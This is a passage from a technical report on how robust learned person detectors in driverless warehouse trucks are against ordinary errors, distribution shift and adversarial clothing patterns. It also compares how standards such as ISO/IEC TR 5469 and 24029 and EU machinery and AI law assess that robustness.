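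Many current detectors, however, make too many ordinary errors to meet a probabilistic safety target, even without attacks. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper about railways, states that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, which falls short of the permitted hazard rates. It gives this as one reason railways do not currently use AI to detect obstacles in safety-critical situations. Accuracy is measured per output and hazards per hour, so the comparison does not show how far the models fall short. But a truck that missed one ordinary entry in 10,000 would exceed the limit in the worked example by a factor of 1,000.

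Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point with the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for an input that the network gets wrong by itself. Every defence they surveyed is vulnerable to this because every one makes some ordinary errors, and many defences increase them. Any worker who walks down the aisle could, by chance, present a truck's detector with such an input.

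### Whether attacks belong to security alone

A manufacturer might instead argue that computed patterns are a security problem, which a different team assesses under different rules. In Khlaaf's definitions, safety aims to prevent a system from harming its surroundings, while security aims to prevent hostile people or conditions from harming the system. These definitions offer the argument some support, because they make a pattern designed to disrupt the detector a security threat.

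The resulting collision still harms a person, and safety engineering exists to prevent such harm. Khlaaf also writes that a threat can lead to a hazard or count as one. A company can therefore use the division to decide which experts should study how people make and obtain the patterns, but the collision still belongs in the safety assessment.

Gilmer and colleagues give a stronger reason to discount many attacks. They examined research on defences against small changes to images and found that it rarely described a realistic attacker. In their best-known example, subtle alterations to a stop sign make a self-driving car misread it. Someone who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car's designers must already handle a missing sign.

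Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to state what an attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker may have to keep a change invisible, may only have to avoid suspicion or preserve the content of a picture, or may face no restriction at all. They could not find a convincing real case in which the change had to be invisible.

That criticism applies only partly to patterned clothing. The clothes do not depend on invisible changes, and researchers have made them and filmed people wearing them. But a worker who wants to keep a truck moving still has easier options than computing a pattern. The stop-sign example also suggests using a distance sensor that can stop the truck regardless of the detector's output. The designer would then not need to estimate how many people own such clothing.

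Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, adds that assuming an attacker is never present is usually too optimistic, and assuming one is always present is usually too pessimistic. An example reproduced in the paper compares two image classifiers, one with a defence that reduces errors under attack but causes more errors otherwise. The defended classifier is the better choice only if an attacker is present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. Unlike the 1.5 in 10 million in the worked example, this threshold only shows when one classifier makes fewer errors than the other, and both could still be far too unreliable for a safety function.

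Keeping the two assessments entirely separate can also leave a gap. In *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020) explain that the two fields calculate risk differently. Safety engineers multiply a hazard's likelihood by its severity, while security engineers consider the threat, the attacker's access, and losses that may include confidential information and reputation. A shirt that costs the company nothing and reveals no secrets could therefore rank low in a security assessment even though it might lead to a death. If the safety team has also excluded all malicious acts, nobody addresses that risk.

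Gleirscher and colleagues describe a framework in which the safety and security teams work separately but meet at fixed "synchronisation points" to exchange information and settle conflicts. For a truck, the security team could report which patterns are on sale, whether they transfer to the detector, and who might wear them. The safety team could use this to estimate q and pₐ and decide whether the truck needs another sensor. If the security team later found a new pattern online, both teams would have to revise their conclusions.

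The IEC technical report TR 63069 recommends that engineers carry out the safety analysis within a security perimeter. This works well against an attack on the truck's software, since access controls can keep outsiders away from the neural network's parameters. It does little against a printed pattern, which reaches the detector through the camera lens.

The manufacturer's instructions could declare patterned clothing outside the detector's intended operating conditions. Pai argues against such exclusions, because failures on abnormal inputs usually mean that engineers have described the operating conditions inadequately, and the description should include abnormal inputs and how often they occur. Excluding them helps only if the truck can detect that it has left its permitted conditions, which it cannot do from the output of a detector that has missed the person wearing the pattern.

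### Whether attacks reveal ordinary errors

Some researchers consider attacks useful evidence even if nobody carries one out, because they may expose a weakness that also causes everyday failures. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, investigated this for networks that label whole images. They compared the smallest deliberate change that causes an error with the errors the networks make when random noise disturbs every pixel.

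The simplest case is a linear model, in which a flat boundary separates the correctly labelled versions of a picture from the wrongly labelled ones. If random noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the distance from the original picture to the nearest error is

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23. In a small colour picture with 3,072 values, typical noise of this strength moves the picture a distance of 5.54. A deliberate change can therefore be more than 20 times smaller than the random noise and still cause an error, because it moves straight towards the boundary while noise moves mostly in irrelevant directions.

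Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks behaved much as the formula predicts, even though their boundaries are not flat. For each test picture, they determined how much noise produced a 1 per cent error rate, then searched for the nearest error. Most results lay close to the line for a linear model. They concluded that small successful attacks should be expected on a network that makes errors in noise.

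Under this formula, a successful attack does not imply that the network makes many ordinary errors. The next table applies the formula to lower error rates with the same noise.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise compared with that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 24 times larger |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 15 times larger |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.52 | 11 times larger |

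Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 makes the smallest change that causes an error only about twice as large. A linear model that fails once in 10 million noisy pictures would still be easy to attack. Gilmer and colleagues mention an experiment with artificial data in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the network's ordinary error rate was below 10⁻⁸. So a detector could meet a strict probabilistic target and remain vulnerable, and a successful attack alone is weak evidence about whether the detector has met the target.

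The training experiments provide better evidence of a shared weakness. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more resistant to noise and blur, and that training with noise made them somewhat more resistant to attacks. They also examined several published defences that later proved ineffective against attacks, and none had improved performance in noise. A noise test is quick and takes little compute, so it could have exposed the failed defences early.

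Other results show that the link is limited. On pictures with the most severe loss of contrast, a network with adversarial training labelled 55 per cent correctly, compared with 85 per cent for a network without it. Adversarial training also worsened performance in fog. It could likewise make a truck's detector worse in a dusty hall, and the change might go unnoticed. If one entry in 10 million involves an evading pattern, a defence that lowers pₐ from 0.65 to 0.05 prevents six misses in 100 million entries. Seven extra misses of ordinary workers in those entries would outweigh that gain, and no normal test programme could detect so small an increase.

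Applying these findings to person detectors requires a further assumption, because Ford and colleagues studied faint changes spread over a whole picture, whereas a printed shirt makes large changes in one part of it. The two weaknesses probably overlap, since training with faint changes to every pixel also gave PBCAT's detector some protection against patterned clothing. But random noise is a poor model of a kneeling worker or a reflective vest. A more direct study would measure how well a dozen person detectors withstand printed patterns and how often they miss people in dust, dim light and unusual postures, then check whether the same detectors do well in all the tests. Without such a study, an assessor could treat a successful attack as a reason to examine ordinary conditions more closely, but not as an estimate of p₀.

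Pai proposes a single figure for a network's total error, made up of a part due to poor robustness and a part due to ordinary unfamiliar inputs. This resembles the formula with q, and it would prevent a manufacturer from reporting only the more favourable part. Pai leaves calculating the robustness part to future work, and suggests that it might depend on how often abnormal inputs occur.

### Checking how rare the patterns are

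That frequency is an assumption that an assessor needs to be able to examine. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments that connect a safety claim to evidence and state the assumptions involved. They name the likelihood of safety-critical situations as a typical unknown and suggest testing such assumptions with data from machines in use. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are valuable, and that no detailed example for AI in machinery is available yet.

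The manufacturer could claim in its safety case that the truck misses at most one entry in 10 million, and support this with separate evidence for p₀, q and pₐ. Tests with complete entries would provide p₀ and pₐ. To estimate q, the manufacturer would have to observe what people wear near its trucks. The detector cannot count the people it misses, but a laser scanner could record every obstacle that the detector did not label as a person, and staff could review the pictures.

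Finding no evading pattern in about 20 million entries would show with 95 per cent confidence that q is below 1.5 in 10 million. The fleet of 1,000 trucks would record that many entries in six months. The estimate would describe only the clothes people wore during those months, and it could become obsolete if an effective pattern went on sale afterwards.

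## What standards and regulators ask for when they assess robustness

An assessor who accepted such an estimate would still have to decide which robustness tests the detector must pass. Several documents of varying legal force address this. EU regulations bind every manufacturer that sells machinery in the EU. Standards are voluntary, but the EU formally recognises some, called harmonised standards, for a particular law. Authorities presume that a product built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Technical specifications are also voluntary and usually cover subjects not yet ready for a full standard, while technical reports only provide information.

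### Guidance on AI in safety functions

The main international guide is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). As Nemko Digital points out, nobody can certify a product under this report alone. The report classifies each application partly by how the machine uses AI. The next table gives examples of its usage levels for a driverless truck.

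| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automated decisions within the safety system | A learned detector decides whether to stop the truck |
| A2 | Works within the safety system without making such decisions | A network looks for faults in the scanner |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A tool writes part of the safety software |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A detector plans routes that keep crates out of the scanner's stop zone |
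| D | Is outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network counts pallets on a separate computer |

Level C includes AI that clearly adds protection and whose failure is not critical, so an assistance function would normally belong there. A detector that can shrink the scanner's zone belongs in A1.

The second part of the classification covers how well engineers can show that the technology is safe. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are sufficient. In Class II they are not, but engineers can fill the gap with additional requirements and tests. For Class III, no suitable methods were known when TR 5469 appeared in 2024. According to the guide, deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III, and the choice between them largely determines whether a learned detector can be a safety function. A critic could argue for Class III because no known defence stops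 every printed pattern. A manufacturer could reply that the required resistance depends on how likely such patterns are, and that tests can show enough resistance for Class II. The guide gives no numerical criterion for choosing between the two classes.

It treats physical attacks as a serious concern and cites stickers that changed a network's output. Developers should evaluate how an attack would affect safety before deciding how much protection is appropriate. The evaluation should consider the camera, the image processing, and the possible attackers and victims. Developers may sometimes omit protection if attackers could harm only themselves. This exception could apply to a worker who computes a pattern to hide from a truck, but not to one who bought a patterned shirt without knowing the truck had a detector. European law leaves less room for the exception because it covers foreseeable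 misuse, even when deliberate.

TR 5469 also warns that randomly resizing or compressing pictures does not always stop an attack. It recommends testing such defences against patterns computed to survive random changes, which is also how printed patches are made to work in the physical world. An assessor could therefore reasonably reject results for a defence that was not tested against attacks designed to defeat it. The guide adds that resistance to attacks can conflict with other safety properties, as when adversarial training made image classifiers perform worse in fog.

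Its term for distribution shift is "data drift". Developers should look for possible causes, such as new lighting, a change of season or a replaced sensor, and plan countermeasures. "Concept drift" means that the correct answer changes although the input looks the same. For example, if a warehouse operator raises a truck's top speed, the detector receives the same pictures but must report people who are farther away.

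For test data, TR 5469 gives four criteria. In the case of a kneeling worker, they would require a manufacturer to show that:

- the test data include kneeling workers, if the risk assessment identified them as a hazard;
- the data cover all reasonable variations, such as different clothes, directions and light;
- there are enough varied examples to test the trained network thoroughly;
- the results stay stable under changes that should not matter, such as a slightly different shade of trousers.

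The amount of data needed depends partly on how much the safety function must reduce risk. An assessor could already use these criteria to reject a single average miss rate, but would have to work out the required number of examples separately.

A joint ISO and IEC group of AI and functional safety experts is developing this guidance into a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry at DIN, the German standards institute, Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will contain examples. Voting on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. BSI, the British standards body, describes the content on security threats as "general considerations", which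 suggests that it will not prescribe a test with printed clothing. Until the series is published, an assessor can borrow ideas from it but cannot certify conformity with it.

ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 technical report, deals with machine learning in the risk assessment of machinery. Its scope excludes safety systems with AI, such as safety-related sensors, so it could help with a robot that learns how to grip parts but not with the learned detector that stops the robot when someone approaches.

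### Measuring robustness without a fixed pass mark

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any product. Part 1, a technical report, divides assessment methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance over many inputs, formal methods prove a property mathematically, and empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement. Part 2, a 2023 standard, covers formal methods. Like robustness certificates for patches, these proofs hold only for changes defined in advance.

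Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) will cover statistical methods. The draft of 8 December 2025 went out for comment and could still change. It requires developers to describe where they intend to use the network and which disturbances they expect there. They must then test each disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. If low light and reflective vests occur together in its customers' warehouses, a manufacturer that tested them only separately would not meet this requirement.

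One method in the draft compares performance under normal and disturbed conditions. The developer sets a limit in advance for how much performance may drop, and the network counts as robust if the drop is smaller. With a limit of 5 percentage points, a detector that misses 40 per cent of people in good light and 42 per cent in poor light would pass, while one that misses 1 per cent and 8 per cent would fail, although the second is far better in both conditions. An assessor therefore needs to set limits for both the miss rate and its increase.

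The draft also describes tests with pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect. A tester could photograph the same worker in the same place with and without a reflective vest and count how often the vest makes the detector miss the worker. This would avoid a weakness of comparing datasets, where the people, cameras and lighting may all differ.

Other methods estimate the probability that a disturbance causes an error. If the permitted probability is 1 in 10 million, a tester who draws random examples needs about 30 million without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the network meets the limit. Multi-level splitting can reduce that number. Suppose one in ten simulated disturbances lowers the detector's confidence score for a worker below 0.9. The software then concentrates on those disturbances, and one in ten of them lowers the score below 0.8. After seven such steps,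 the estimated probability is 0.1⁷, or 1 in 10 million, and each step may have needed only a few thousand pictures.

That estimate describes the simulated disturbances around the chosen pictures, not how often kneeling workers or unfamiliar racks will appear in front of the truck. According to the ISO/IEC draft, statistical methods, unlike some formal ones, provide no guarantee, but they can search more widely and find examples of errors.

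The draft's section on measuring adversarial robustness is very short. The tester applies standard attack methods, limits how much they may change the input, and counts the errors. The draft describes adversarial examples as slightly changed inputs, but a printed shirt substantially changes a large part of the picture. A detector could pass this test and still miss everyone in adversarial clothing, so an assessor would have to request a physical test separately.

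Once the network is in use, the developer must regularly collect representative data and check them against the original limits. The draft also recommends, but does not require, testing whether the network has become less robust after being moved to hardware with less precise arithmetic. This would matter if a manufacturer tested a detector on a large graphics card and then compressed it to run on a truck's computer.

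In every case the developer chooses the limit and must justify it. IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 technical specification for sensors that protect people, comes closer to setting a pass mark. Its formula, which Morikawa and Matsubara apply to learned components, gave the limit of one miss in 10 million entries in the earlier truck example. The specification covers environmental influences such as light and dust, but it includes no test with computed patterns and no method for collecting a fair sample of entries for a learned detector.

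### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a third party to assess six categories of higher-risk products, according to a European Parliament summary. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another is machinery with embedded systems of this kind, if the maker has not sold those systems separately.

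The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms. Developers normally train a person detector and fix its parameters before selling it, so it does not learn in use. Such a detector is outside both categories if the term covers only systems that keep learning, but inside them if it covers any system whose behaviour came from machine learning.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours the broad reading. It argues that the law is about behaviour that is hard to predict, and that freezing a network does not make its responses to unfamiliar inputs predictable. The patterned-clothing experiments support that point, since nearly all of them fooled frozen networks. But behaviour can be unpredictable without evolving, and Intertek's reading would also create more work for companies that sell assessments.

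The Regulation's wording gives some support to the narrow reading. Under Annex III, as quoted by IBF Solutions, a machinery compliance company, manufacturers must consider hazards that may arise during the machine's lifecycle as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. This seems to mean changes after the machine goes on sale, and a frozen network does not change then unless the manufacturer updates it.

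However, the narrow reading, which counts only networks that keep learning as self-evolving, would leave the two categories almost empty. At usage levels A to C, the international technical report TR 5469 permits only networks that have finished learning before use, because otherwise a machine could drift from the behaviour that engineers tested. Under the narrow reading, the Regulation would therefore require outside assessment for a design that TR 5469 keeps out of safety functions, but not for the design that manufacturers actually use. This makes the broad reading more plausible, although a technical report has no authority over what a law means.

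A company that sells a frozen detector separately may need an outside assessor on either reading, because another list in the Regulation covers protective devices designed to detect people. Manufacturers of these devices may do the assessment themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the Regulation. The list appears to cover only devices sold separately, so a truck maker that builds a frozen detector into its own trucks might still avoid outside assessment on the narrow reading.

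The European Commission could clarify the term in its official guide. So far it has released only draft chapters, according to IBF Solutions, and the guide will not bind the courts. A manufacturer that wants to avoid repeating its assessment would be safer to assume that its detector is covered.

### Article 15 and the delegated act

The most direct legal requirement for robustness is Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. These would reasonably include a dirty lens or an unfamiliar warehouse.

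High-risk systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against several named types of attack, including adversarial examples, which Article 15 describes as inputs designed to make a model err. A computed pattern on a shirt fits that description. If a detector misses someone in a reflective vest or other workwear, an assessor would have to examine the failure under the general robustness requirement, because nobody designed the clothing to deceive the detector.

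Article 15 sets no maximum miss rate or attack success rate. It requires the developer to state in the instructions the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but a developer could choose average precision, which does not show the miss rate at the threshold the machine uses.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) ended the direct application of the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, to machines, because manufacturers might otherwise have had to comply with two overlapping laws. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislators. These rules must reflect Article 15 and the AI Act's requirements on data, risk management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by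 2 August 2028, but the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act.

The Machinery Regulation will apply for up to about eighteen months before the AI-specific requirements do. During that time, its general requirements remain binding, including those on foreseeable misuse and malicious attempts. Control systems must also keep a tracing log for at least five years, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). An assessor can already object to a detector that misses people in ordinary workwear, but cannot yet cite a machinery rule that explicitly mentions adversarial examples.

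Until equivalent standards exist for machinery, manufacturers may use harmonised standards under the AI Act instead. Writing from the perspective of European trade unions, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They describe the period until August 2028 as a limbo for workers. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks in Europe, is more cautious, noting that the legislators intend to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them and that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

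The unclear term behind the dispute over frozen networks also affects whether these future rules apply. Under the AI Act, a safety component in a machine counts as high-risk only if the law requires a third party to assess the product, and the delegated acts will cover only high-risk systems. If a truck maker's frozen detector needs no outside assessment, the manufacturer would not have to meet the new robustness requirements modelled on Article 15.

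### Assistance now or safety functions later

Assessors and developers disagree about what they could prove even with complete rules. Marcel Beckers of the German accident insurance organisation DGUV takes the cautious position. In *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz* (2025), he writes that a rigorous safety proof for AI is not possible with classical methods, partly because a tiny change in conditions can have a large effect on a network's decision. ISO 13849 and the wider functional safety standard IEC 61508 still apply to a safety system that contains AI, but engineers can apply only some of the standards' methods to it.

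Beckers recommends using AI in assistance functions for now. A manufacturer can add such a function without proving that it meets a performance level if other safeguards already make the machine safe enough. German test bodies have written a procedure for these systems, GS-BAU-70, which requires reliability and clear information for users but includes no technical tests specifically for AI. A certificate under this procedure does not show that a detector is good enough to serve as a safety function.

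His argument is about classical methods and current rules, and he expects a proof to become more likely as research and standards develop. Thumm and colleagues calculated a PFH_D bound for a learned system, which shows what a newer method might look like, but the bound depends on the conditions in use matching those in the calibration data.

Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) is working towards such a proof through iterative assurance, in which developers build the detector and the argument for its safety together. If tests show that the detector misses kneeling workers, developers can add training data, change the design or restrict where the machine operates, then revise the argument and test again. This approach suits weaknesses that testers can find and measure, but it is harder to apply to adversarial patterns because a new pattern can appear after the last round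 of tests.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an inadequate detector will pass by luck. If a manufacturer tests 20 successive inadequate versions, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions failed before one passed, and require a final test on data that the manufacturer did not use in development.

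Fraunhofer IKS demonstrates its detector alongside light barriers, so the demonstration does not show that the detector could protect people by itself. This arrangement is close to what Beckers recommends. Fraunhofer IKS and Beckers differ mainly on whether further evidence could eventually justify removing the conventional safeguard.

An assistance function can still cause harm if people come to depend on it. Ståhl and Romani imagine an experienced forklift driver whose new vehicle uses AI to detect an imminent collision and brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, and the vehicle does not brake because the system fails to recognise the person. If the manufacturer had classified the system as assistance, it would not have needed a performance level, even though the driver may have become less watchful because of it. Beckers recognises part of this risk and calls on manufacturers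 to make the AI's limits clear to users.

Calling a detector "assistance" does not necessarily remove it from the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. Machinery standards define a safety function more narrowly. A camera that warns a forklift driver about people would probably meet the Act's definition. The European Union excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or automation, but includes any system whose failure would endanger people. Ståhl and Romani fear that narrowing the definition further could exclude AI-supported braking. The manufacturer determines the intended purpose, so an assessor should compare the manufacturer's description with how workers use the machine.

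### Failure types covered by each document

The documents overlap most on ordinary disturbances and least on printed patterns. In the next table, "attack" means an input designed to make the network give a wrong output.

| Document | Force | Image corruption | Distribution shift | Attack | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance | Yes, through stability tests | Yes, as drift | Yes, including physical attacks | None |
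| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | Draft | AI risks in general | AI risks in general | General considerations | None published |
| ISO/TR 22100-5 | Guidance | Excludes safety systems with AI | Excludes safety systems with AI | Excludes safety systems with AI | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Guidance | Overview of methods | Overview of methods | Overview of methods | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard | Changes defined in advance | Limited | Changes defined in advance | Developer defines the property to prove |
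| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft standard | Yes | Yes | Mainly slight changes to inputs | Developer sets the limit |
| IEC TS 62998-1 | Voluntary specification | Environmental influences on sensors | No specific test for learned models | No test with computed patterns | Derived from permitted failures per hour |
| Machinery Regulation | Law from 20 January 2027 | Outside influences on controls | Foreseeable conditions of use | Foreseeable malicious attempts | None |
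| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, to reach machinery through delegated acts by 2 August 2028 | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms | Yes, names adversarial examples | None |
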